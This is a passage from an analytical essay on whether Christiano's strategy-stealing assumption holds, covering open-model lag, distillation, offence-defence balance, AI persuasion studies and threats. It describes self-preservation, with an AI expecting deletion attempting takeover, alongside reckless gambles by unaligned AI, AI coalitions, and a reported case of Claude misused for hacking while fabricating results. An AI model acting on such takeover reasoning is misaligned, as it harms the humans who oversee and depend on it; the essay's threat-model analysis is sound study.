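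AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models from most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. However, two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match them. By October, Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on a separate index of hacking ability in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

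Comparisons between countries give similar figures, partly because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on software, hacking, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and put it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI 2026). On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model seemed only two months behind. CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide, because CAISI settled on its tests before seeing the results and two of them used questions that are not public. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) implies that GLM-5.2 lags by about six months overall and four in hacking.

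All these figures measure the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now. The L in the lag formula is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal if both sides improve steadily, but not after a sudden jump. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), estimated both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 was about as good as the best American models of four to five months earlier. If Chinese models kept improving at their usual pace, they would match Mythos Preview about 11 months after its April launch, or in just under 9 months if the fastest-improving Chinese companies kept to their own trends. These forecasts depend on preliminary scores and on an indirect estimate for Mythos Preview.

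The choice of test also affects whether the gap seems to be closing. scaling01 found that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if present trends continued on one popular index, which heavily weights everyday coding and office tasks, but that the trend lines never cross on Epoch's index. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's hacking skills were well below those of the newest leading models.

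### Why months in model quality are not months in wealth

A developer that is seven months behind in model quality doesn't leave its country seven months behind in wealth. A bank or a farm can buy access to the leading model on the day it goes on sale, whichever company made it. The lag then mainly affects which developer earns the profit. In addition, most of a country's wealth is in things like land, buildings and skills, which people keep even when a foreign model scores better.

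Followers can also compete on price. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost about $6 a task, while the older American model it matched cost $15, on tasks that both could solve every time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that raised Anthropic's yearly revenue above $65 billion. A customer who needs only that kind of work may have no reason to pay for the leader's latest model.

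A follower with an equally good model may still produce much less. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If two groups have the same model and one has ten times the computing power, it can run about ten times as many copies. Waiting a few months won't by itself close this gap. A short lead can also be decisive where only the first to act gains anything, for example in using a flaw in a rival's software before the rival repairs it.

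### When the leader makes others wait

Some of the lag comes from decisions to withhold models, chips or knowledge. A developer can give a new model to its own staff first. The blogger scaling01 notes that, according to Anthropic's documents, its employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic released the model to selected organisations through its Glasswing project on 7 April. About nine weeks later, the public got Fable 5, which scaling01 rates almost as highly. If the February version was as good as the April one, Anthropic's staff were about 15 weeks ahead of its ordinary customers.

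Internal use could matter more as AI gets better at AI research. Epoch AI describes the gains so far as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", though it expects that to change within a few years. A developer that uses its best model to build the next one could then widen its lead before anyone else had seen the first.

Companies can also release a model while holding back some of what it can do. CAISI measured the full abilities of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 using versions with some safeguards switched off. The versions on general release have those safeguards on, so a member of the public can't do everything that a trusted tester can with the same model.

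American export controls delay Chinese developers by making the best chips hard to get, and China's own chip industry is too far behind to supply them. Epoch AI thinks this shortage makes the gap between the two countries unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and it quotes the head of Zhipu AI saying the gap may be growing. The longer-term outcome is harder to predict because Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad, or eventually buy good chips at home.

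Developers also try to stop others from distilling their models, which means training another model on their models' answers. Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising way for developers with less computing power to keep up. In one experiment, a small model trained on the answers of DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, against 79.8 per cent for R1. A much smaller model trained the same way reached only 28.9 per cent. About 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) were enough for this kind of training, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of computing power, but not a tenfold one.

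Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and Google has made similar complaints. Fast Company Middle East reports that one party allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it worked. If the developers blocked distillation, followers would have to rely more on published research, hiring the leaders' staff, and their own experiments. Copying from research is slower than distillation. A team of academics needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Even a company that knows exactly what to do may need three months to train a new model, and the leader keeps improving meanwhile.

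Safety is a serious reason for some of these restrictions. A developer can monitor a closed model, ban users who abuse it, or withdraw it. Once the developer has published a model's weights, it can do none of this, and anyone with the weights can remove most of the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved writing working attacks on software. AISI therefore sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have equally good models without safeguards.

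Only defenders with access get this time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of Hugging Face, which hosts open models and used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive thinks sharing such defences can stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't change their methods in a week as a criminal gang can.

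The restrictions would shift shares even if both sides of that argument are right about safety. If Anthropic gives a bank its best model three months before the bank's competitors can buy it, the bank gets three months of growth that they don't. This weakens the every-group claim even when there is a good reason for the delay. The restrictions could still help the majority claim, since they may also keep the strongest tools from an unaligned AI or from people who would release one. A government could reduce the shift in shares by giving early access to a wide range of defenders, including hospitals and small countries, or by making early users share the profits. Rules that slow only the leaders would shorten the lag. The Next Web reports that the White House's new voluntary reviews of cyber risk cover certain closed models but, so far, not open ones, which may give open developers a little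 time to catch up.

### Growth decides how much a lag costs

At present rates of growth, it makes little difference whether followers are four months behind or eight. If two equal economies grew at 3 per cent a year and the lag applied to all their wealth, the follower would hold 49.8 per cent of their combined wealth with a four-month lag and 49.5 per cent with an eight-month lag. If wealth doubled every four months, the same uncertainty about the lag would matter a great deal, because the follower's share would be 33 per cent with the shorter lag and 20 per cent with the longer one.

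Growth forecasts differ about as widely as the rows of the first table. Davidson acknowledged that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly, and if they are right, late copying is one of the assumption's smallest problems. If AI instead made growth ten times as fast, as some of the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* imply, an economy seven months behind an otherwise equal rival would hold about 46 per cent of their combined total. The share falls below 1 per cent only in extreme cases, such as when wealth doubles every month.

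The rapid progress of AI models is weak evidence for the extreme cases. scaling01 points out that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. But doubling the task length doesn't double a model's value in every business, and factories and power stations still take time to build.

Faster growth might also come with faster copying. If AI made the economy grow ten times as fast and let followers copy ten times as fast, gL would stay the same and so would the follower's share. AI could plausibly speed up understanding a rival's product or designing a similar one. It would do much less to shorten a delay that a government or company had imposed on purpose, such as an export ban, which lasts until someone lifts it. In a fast-growing economy, a six-month wait for access to a model could reduce a group's share more than years of slow copying would today.

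## Can destructive technology give a small group outsized power?

A group that copies a profitable strategy late still makes some profit, but retaliating against an attack doesn't repair the damage. Suppose an unaligned AI holds 1 unit of resources, humans hold 99, and the AI finds a weapon that destroys nine tenths of whatever its enemy owns. If it attacks and humans retaliate with the same weapon, humans have 9.9 units left and the AI has 0.1. Humans still hold 99 per cent of the total, but nine tenths of the world's wealth is gone. If the weapon works only against humans, they can't retaliate with it. One attack then cuts their share to about 91 per cent, and a second cuts it to just under half.

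Taylor's theorem doesn't cover either case, because it assumes that the players divide a prize of fixed size.

### Keeping people alive

The weapon that works only against humans illustrates the fourth failure on Christiano's list, that humans are fragile. Aligned AI has to keep people alive, along with the crops, clean air and ecosystems they depend on. An AI that doesn't care about people could gain from a pandemic or a famine, and a virus released in reply wouldn't hurt it.

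In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), Steven Byrnes doubts that people with well-behaved AI could reliably protect everyone from an AI that had escaped control, partly because destroying things is often easier than protecting them. Most owners of a well-behaved AI would also want it to obey the law and respect other people's property, so they wouldn't let it break into strangers' computers to hunt for dangerous systems, while the escaped AI could break into any computer it liked. Defenders might also have to agree on drastic measures before anything had gone wrong, when few people would see the need.

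Machines are fragile too, because AI now depends on chip factories, power stations and the people who repair them. An AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. But this protects people only until robots can maintain and build the machines, and an AI that plans far ahead could wait. Humans could use the delay to prepare vaccines, food stores and shelters. If these preparations cost a fixed amount, a majority could easily afford them, but a small country that had to develop its own vaccines would spend a much larger share of its wealth.

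### Gambling with everyone's lives

Christiano's eighth failure is recklessness, meaning that some parties accept risks that others refuse. Suppose an AI with 1 per cent of all influence can take a gamble that has a 90 per cent chance of doubling its share and a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and destroying the AI. The gamble raises its expected share from 1 per cent to 1.8, so an AI that cares only about its expected share will take it. Humans' expected share falls from 99 per cent to 88.2.

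Copying the AI's gamble would make matters worse. If each of the 99 human groups took a similar one, the chance that anyone survived all hundred would be about 1 in 38,000. Small parties are the most likely to start such a contest, because they have the most to gain from a larger share and the least to lose if the world ends, while a party that already holds 99 per cent can gain almost nothing.

An AI may also gamble because it expects to lose everything anyway. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) argue that an AI that wants to survive and expects its developers to delete it could sensibly try to take over even with a low chance of success. It could also overestimate its chances. They therefore think people may face early attacks from systems no stronger than humanity. Such attacks would be easier to defeat and would warn people of worse ones,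 but an AI with little chance of winning could still do great damage.

Christiano ranked recklessness low, and there is a fair case for that. A party can gain from recklessness only if a strategy both offers an unusual advantage and endangers everyone. Most ways of gaining influence, such as running a better business, don't endanger the world. When a strategy does both, the rest of the world loses far more than the reckless party gains, so a majority has good reason to ban it. The majority could also pay the party to stop, though that would encourage others to make threats. A ban works only if the majority can detect the strategy and stop it in time.

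### How much does size count in a fight?

Economists describe fights with a contest function, a formula that turns each side's resources into its chance of winning. Gordon Tullock used the best-known version in *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980) to study people who spend money competing for a prize, such as a favour from the government. Jack Hirshleifer compared it with an alternative in *Conflict and Rent-Seeking Success Functions* (1989). If two sides have resources R₁ and R₂, the first side's chance of winning is

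p₁ = R₁ᵐ / (R₁ᵐ + R₂ᵐ)

The number m measures how much an advantage in resources counts. This table shows the chance of winning for a side with 10 per cent of all resources and for a side with 1 per cent:

| m | Side with 10% | Side with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 25% | 9% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.01% |

If the winner takes everything, a side's expected share equals its chance of winning. Conflict between unequal sides therefore preserves their expected shares only when m is exactly 1, which is not guaranteed. When m is 2, a small country that has to fight a large one can expect to lose nearly everything, even if its AI is equally good. When m is ½, an unaligned AI with 1 per cent of resources can expect to get 9 per cent of the future.

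Christiano's division of humanity into 99 groups avoids part of this problem. In a contest between many parties, each party's chance of winning is its resources raised to the power m, divided by the sum of that quantity for all parties. A hundred equal parties therefore have a 1 per cent chance each, whatever m is, and humans together have a 99 per cent chance. If the human groups unite, their chance rises to 99.99 per cent when m is 2 but falls to 91 per cent when m is ½. The fall is slightly odd, because a united army could still fight as 99 separate units. A low m makes more sense if the large side can't spread its strength like this, for example because it has cities to protect and its enemy has none.

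The formula treats attack and defence alike, but offence-dominant technology gives the attacker's resources extra weight, because causing damage takes far fewer resources than preventing it. Suppose m is 1 and each unit used for attack counts as much as nine used for defence. An attacker with 10 per cent of resources then has an even chance against a defender with 90 per cent. But if the larger side attacks first, it wins almost 99 per cent of the time. The technology therefore also makes the small group very easy to destroy, unless the group can hide.

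In Tullock's version, doubling both sides' resources never changes the odds. Hirshleifer's alternative makes the odds depend on the difference between the sides' resources instead of the ratio, so doubling 90 units against 10 to 180 against 20 makes the fight more one-sided. Whether total resources affect the odds matters because AI could give every side far more soldiers, drones or hackers at once.

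### When both sides can do more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe study this question for invasions and software attacks. They find that in each case, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

They compare a defender to someone building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it much more than twice as useful. The German army exploited such a gap in 1940, when French fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border.

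Their model of an invasion works in a similar way. Suppose there are ten places to attack, an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a place to break through, and at most one unit of an army can usefully fight in one place. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. If each army has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each place, and the attacker breaks through easily by sending its whole army to one of them. If each army has five units, the defender has half a unit at each place. The attacker still can't use more than one unit at any place, so it can't break through.

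For software, they count the flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not. If a system contains N flaws, and the two sides make enough effort to find A and D of them, the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D)/N

flaws to use, as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. With 100 flaws in the system, the formula gives:

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws for an attacker making equal effort | Usable flaws for an attacker making a ninth of the effort |
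|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| 45 | 24.8 | 2.8 |
| 90 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the one that matters for a small group. The group's attackers do as well when the defender finds 90 flaws as when it finds nine, because their own effort has also grown tenfold. One good flaw may be enough to break into a system, so the defender isn't safe until it has found nearly all the flaws.

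The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently and that nobody adds new ones. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. New software helps the attacker by bringing new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automated searching ambiguous, but they think defenders would clearly benefit if tools could eventually find most flaws faster than programmers introduced them. Even then, a flaw would remain open to attack until someone installed the repair.

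A weapon follows this pattern only if the defender can cover every point of attack and full cover at a point stops the attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe think these conditions probably fail for missiles but may hold for swarms of drones. They left attacks with pathogens for later work. More investment on all sides might therefore make computers safer without making people safer from disease.

### When anyone can use the weapon

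The contest function describes two sides who want to win. With a sufficiently destructive weapon, a disaster can happen even if nobody could win anything. Suppose 1,000 actors can each use a catastrophic weapon, and each has a 0.01 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one uses it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Over ten years, the risk is about 63 per cent. The risk is the same whether the actors hold equal shares of the world's wealth or one of them holds 99 per cent. A rich majority that has no wish to use the weapon doesn't make the other actors any less likely to use it. To reduce the risk, the majority has to disarm them, change their minds or limit the damage.

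The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagined an extreme case in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could try to keep the method secret or ban the materials, but other scientists would rediscover the method, and glass and metal are everywhere. Bostrom thinks hundreds of people would probably each destroy a city, out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is hard to produce, and he considers this a matter of luck.

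Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from preparing secret attacks, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate on matters of vital security. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

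He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He also describes other ways it could come true. A weapon might let whichever state struck first survive unharmed, so that even peaceful states attacked out of fear. Or billions of people might each do something profitable and slightly harmful, as with climate change but with far worse results. In both cases the danger comes from ordinary self-interest. Christiano's argument helps little with the second, because the harm comes from people copying one another's profitable behaviour.

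### Deterrence and policing

Majorities do have ways to protect themselves. Nuclear powers have deterred one another by making sure they could strike back after an attack. Submarines helped because an enemy was very unlikely to find and sink them all at once. Copying a rival's strategy works in this case because once both superpowers could retaliate, neither could expect to gain from striking first. But the threat of retaliation works only against an attacker who wants to survive, has something to lose, and can't hide its identity.

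Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million can't be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He suggests that halving their number might reduce the overall risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance how destructive a new weapon will be. If a single user could cause a catastrophe, 4,000 potential users would still be far too many, and if it took 100,000 users, the world would have been safe even before the halving.

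He argues that only very close surveillance could give general protection against such people. In his illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings for signs of an attack, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that, at about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1 per cent of its output. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* says that critics often exaggerate his position. He says mass surveillance would be necessary if a sufficiently terrible weapon became easy to make, not that governments should introduce it now. He also acknowledges serious objections but doesn't try to weigh them.

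Such policing could save the strategy-stealing assumption's majority claim by stopping a small hostile group before it acts. But whoever ran the system would have extraordinary power over everyone else. If they used it to suppress dissent, they could take influence from every group that opposed them, so the every-group claim might fail because of the measures that kept humanity alive. Policing within countries also would not stop a government that wants to use the weapon itself, which is why Bostrom argues for much stronger global governance as well.

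A less drastic approach is to develop defences before the weapons they protect against. Bostrom recommends faster work on detecting disease outbreaks, for example, and slower work on technologies that would make mass destruction easier. He also suggests carefully screening staff in certain laboratories, since only specialists may be able to use a new weapon at first. Otto and SammyDMartin propose separate defences for computers, public health and physical infrastructure. They want these to work against both a sudden attack by an AI that its developer hasn't yet released and a slower attack in which AI spreads through important systems before striking. Such measures can protect small groups as well as large ones without giving anyone control over those groups, but they help only where a good defence exists.

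Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is more optimistic, partly because rates of death in conflict show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* accepts that this stability is interesting but finds it less reassuring. War deaths don't measure how easy it is to attack. People may avoid war because they know how destructive it would be, so deaths could stay constant while the potential for destruction grew. The graph also uses a logarithmic scale, which makes large changes look small. And the record includes only wars that humanity survived, so it provides little evidence about a weapon that would cause extinction.

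Making attack easier isn't always worse for the countries involved. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can stay safe without spending much on arms. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large armies to prevent war and fight large wars when prevention fails. When attack has a large advantage, wars are likely but smaller, quicker and cheaper. This result offers little reassurance if the weapon is a pandemic, because an attacker's advantage wouldn't limit the damage.

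### What AI has done for hackers and defenders

Evidence from 2025 shows AI helping both sides in computer security. In a competition that DARPA, the US military research agency, finished in August 2025, seven teams built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. The systems found 54 of these and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and supplied repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 a task. Work like this moves defenders down the rows of the table above, but attackers can use similar tools. Finding a flaw also seems to have been easier than repairing it, which leaves a gap for attackers to use.

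In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The attackers got into only a small number of their targets. Claude also made up some results, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check what it reported. The account comes from Anthropic, whose own product was misused, and the group was well funded and might have managed some of the attacks without AI. Still, the case showed that AI can do most of the labour in a real campaign, which would otherwise take more people than a small group usually has.

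Such help is unlikely to stay with a few companies, since AISI found that open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. As open-weight models spread, the number of possible attackers in the 1,000-actor example grows, even if every group's share of wealth stays the same. Small defenders also gain a tool they control, as Hugging Face did. This evidence doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Researchers would need to compare the harm from successful attacks with the harm that better defences prevented, but prevented harm often can't be counted.

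### What AI has done for novices in biology

The biological evidence depends heavily on whether researchers test knowledge or practical skill. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asks difficult questions about problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22 per cent of questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 44 per cent. But a model's correct answers don't show that someone without training could use them to do the work.

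*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a direct test. From June to August 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted laboratory tasks that together represented the steps of producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

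The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant either. On the task where AI seemed to help most, 69 per cent succeeded with it and 55 per cent without it. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success or substantially increased it.

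The null result is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It is weaker evidence about rare cases, because fewer than ten people in the trial completed the sequence. It also provides little evidence about newer models or about trained scientists, who might need help with only one difficult step.

Rare cases matter most when a single success could cause a catastrophe. If AI raised each of the 1,000 actors' yearly chance of attacking by a factor of 1.4, from 0.01 to 0.014 per cent, the chance of at least one attack in a year would rise from 9.5 to about 13 per cent. The trial doesn't show that this would happen, since its participants had no wish to harm anyone and a laboratory task is only part of an attack. But a small effect would be hard to detect in a trial of 153 people and could still do great harm to everyone else.

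## Which strategies work only for holders of certain values?

A value-sensitive strategy works only, or works better, for agents with particular values, so others can't copy it with equal success. For example, an AI that doesn't need people could release a deadly virus. An agent might also gain an advantage because its values are easy to spread, it can threaten what others care about, it can easily join forces with others, or it will do things that others refuse to do.

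Strategies that only one side would want to use matter here when they also bring that side more influence. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of an AI that has 10 per cent of all power and turns everything it owns into paperclips. People wouldn't copy that, but they lose only that 10 per cent, because making paperclips doesn't gain the AI any more power. Christiano imagines a parliament with obscure rules that let members manoeuvre in favour of some values and not others. Members with different values can't copy those moves. Their group could keep the option of setting up another parliament, but he wasn't sure that even this would put them on equal terms.

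### Persuasion

An aligned AI takes its goals from a person, so anyone who changes that person's mind also redirects the AI. This is the fifth failure on Christiano's list. An unaligned AI with a fixed goal doesn't have this weakness. Christiano thought people could protect themselves by talking to others only in tightly controlled settings, but doubted that they would want to. People can fairly easily accept keeping away from something frightening, but giving up ordinary contact with others would be a much greater sacrifice.

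Christiano's sixth failure can happen without an unaligned AI. It may be easier to win people over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to complicated and subtle values. Believers in the simple ideology can then gain influence through persuasion better than anyone else can. Christiano considered this more important than the fifth failure because it could happen before AI becomes very powerful. He didn't object to every change of mind, since his own views came partly from other people's arguments. But if someone used a computer to search for an argument that would make people want a more complex universe, he wouldn't assume it was fine for people to be converted by it.

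Shares depend on the difference in appeal between two views, not on how persuasive AI makes both of them. Suppose 1 per cent of people hold a simple ideology. If it loses as many followers as it gains, it stays at 1 per cent, however many people change sides. But suppose each follower at first brings in a net gain of about one person a decade, and this gain falls in proportion to the share of people left to convert. The ideology then reaches half the population in about 46 years.

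Recent experiments leave little doubt that AI can persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. When the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as they could, a conversation moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point.

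AI can also beat skilled human persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and slowly as a human, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate test, AI increased real charitable donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

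However, in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' political experiments, AI and humans argued for the same ten positions, which the debaters had chosen because they expected to argue them well. The researchers therefore measured who persuades best, not which views spread most easily. AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, come closer to the comparison needed to test Christiano's argument, because they had AI argue both sides. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the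 theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between these two effects could easily be due to chance. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the false side had no clear advantage or disadvantage.

Arguing for the truth worked better in some respects. In the same experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard arguments against their theory changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard arguments for it. In a later experiment, arguments against the theories had a much larger effect on what people said they would post online. And when the researchers corrected the model's false claims straight after the conversation, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

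In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) also found that the truth had only a limited advantage. They ran four experiments, the first with 123 students, in which people discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an adviser. True claims were more persuasive only when people were already very confident in their own answer. People who learned the right answer after each conversation soon distrusted an AI that was always wrong, and followed it 21 per cent of the time. Without that feedback, people followed it 48 per cent of the time. People deciding what they want from the distant future will rarely get such quick feedback.

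These results support the fifth failure better than the sixth. They suggest that a rival could change the mind of the person an aligned AI serves, at least for a while. But none of the experiments tested a simple ideology against a subtle one, so we can't tell from them whether some values have a lasting advantage. The rough balance between true and false claims slightly supports the strategy-stealing assumption, because it suggests that groups with very different views could use the same methods with similar success.

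The largest advantage one side had in changing beliefs came from how a developer built its model. In Costello and colleagues' last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually argued for conspiracy theories when told to. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given the same instruction, usually argued against them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that suppliers could tilt political contests by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to them.

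A group whose views the suppliers disliked could turn to open-weight models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues added a second model that chose the most persuasive of several replies. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o.

### Threats

The seventh way Christiano says the strategy-stealing assumption could fail is that some parties can make threats that others can't copy. Suppose X-agents hold 99 per cent of everything and Y-agents hold 1 per cent. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless the two sides split it evenly. If the X-agents are sure the Y-agents will carry out the threat, the X-agents do better to accept, since half the world is worth more to them than none.

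The X-agents could make a similar threat, but it would hardly ever raise their expected share. The Y-agents risk the 1 per cent they already have for a chance of another 49. Even if they always carried out the threat when refused, it would raise their expected share as long as the X-agents were more than 2 per cent likely to give in. If the X-agents threatened destruction to get the last 1 per cent, they would risk 99 to gain 1, so they would need to be more than 99 per cent sure that the Y-agents would give in.

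Dividing the majority into 99 groups doesn't solve the problem either, because if each of the hundred parties demanded half the world, their demands would add up to fifty worlds. Lukas Finnveden noted in the comments under Christiano's post that threats to destroy things also violate Taylor's assumption of a fixed total.

Smaller demands are harder to refuse. The X-agents should accept an even split only if they think there is at least about an even chance that the Y-agents will carry out their threat. If the Y-agents demand only one more per cent of the world, conceding is worthwhile even if that chance is only slightly above 1 per cent. But each concession would encourage other minorities to make their own threats.

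The majority could therefore commit in advance to refusing every threat. If the Y-agents know the X-agents will never give in, carrying out the threat can only lose them their own 1 per cent, so they have no reason to make it. AI might make this commitment easier to believe, because the X-agents could hand the decision to a system they couldn't later overrule.

The majority has to commit to refusing before the Y-agents commit to their threat. If the Y-agents have already committed to destroying the world after a refusal, a majority that refuses loses everything. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, and if both commit without knowing that the other has, the world ends. The majority's AI would also have to distinguish threats from ordinary hard bargaining, or it would turn down many useful trades.

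Wei Dai worried more generally that some important decisions may have to come early in an agent's thinking, however much time has passed. People who compete for resources first and decide what to do with them later might then decide too late. Finnveden replied that only some kinds of thinking would matter. Working out how to bargain with other civilisations might do harm, but designing better cooling for computers should not.

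Dai also suggested a way for a rival to exploit an AI that copies it. The rival looks for a claim that the copier can't check with its human user and that, if true, would mean the rival was likely to win a future war. The rival treats the claim as probably true, waits for the copier to do the same, and then demands a very favourable deal. Christiano wasn't sure he understood the example, but repeated that his aligned AI wouldn't literally copy its rival.

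Refusing to give in to threats doesn't deter people who would be happy to see the world destroyed. Dai pointed out that some people want to kill everyone to end suffering, and could build AI with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want an empty universe have an advantage. The majority has to disarm such people, as it would Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual".

Christiano's broader reply is that a large majority can stop a minority from using a harmful strategy, so it doesn't have to copy that strategy. The X-agents have 99 times as much to spend on inspections and defence. But the X-agents must act before the Y-agents can destroy the world, because trying to disarm them later might provoke the attack. Christiano had no strong view on how serious the problem of threats was, though he could imagine it being "a big deal".

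Disarmament also protects the majority better than the minority. A majority that can disarm any small group can also take that group's property, and the disarmed group has no weapon to deter it. The Y-agents would keep their 1 per cent only if the X-agents chose to leave it alone or some institution made them.

### Coordination

The ninth failure is that AIs with goals that are easy to state may cooperate more easily than humans. Suppose one AI wants as many paperclips as possible and another wants as many staples as possible. They could build a single AI that values both, give it everything they own, and never need to argue about how to use it. People who don't yet know what they want can't write down such a compromise, so human groups that pool their resources need a way to decide later who may use them and for what. Christiano feared that unaligned AIs with 1 per cent of resources might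 form one very efficient coalition, while humans failed to form 99 others to compete with it.

People could copy the merger by choosing a fixed goal immediately, but they would give up the flexibility that Christiano built into his definition. How much influence they would lose by not merging depends on how much the AIs gain from it. A one-time increase of a quarter in what the AIs get from their resources would raise their share from 1 per cent to about 1.25 per cent, but if merging made them grow faster every year, their share would keep rising.

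Christiano thought people already had adequate ways to share control. For example, ten groups with equal resources could hold a lottery for everything they own. Each group would have a one-in-ten chance of winning, so its expected share would stay the same, and the winner could act alone. The groups could also gather resources now and hold the lottery much later. This would give them time to become wiser and to agree on how to use the resources before anyone knew who would win. A lottery still needs some way to make the nine losers hand over what they own.

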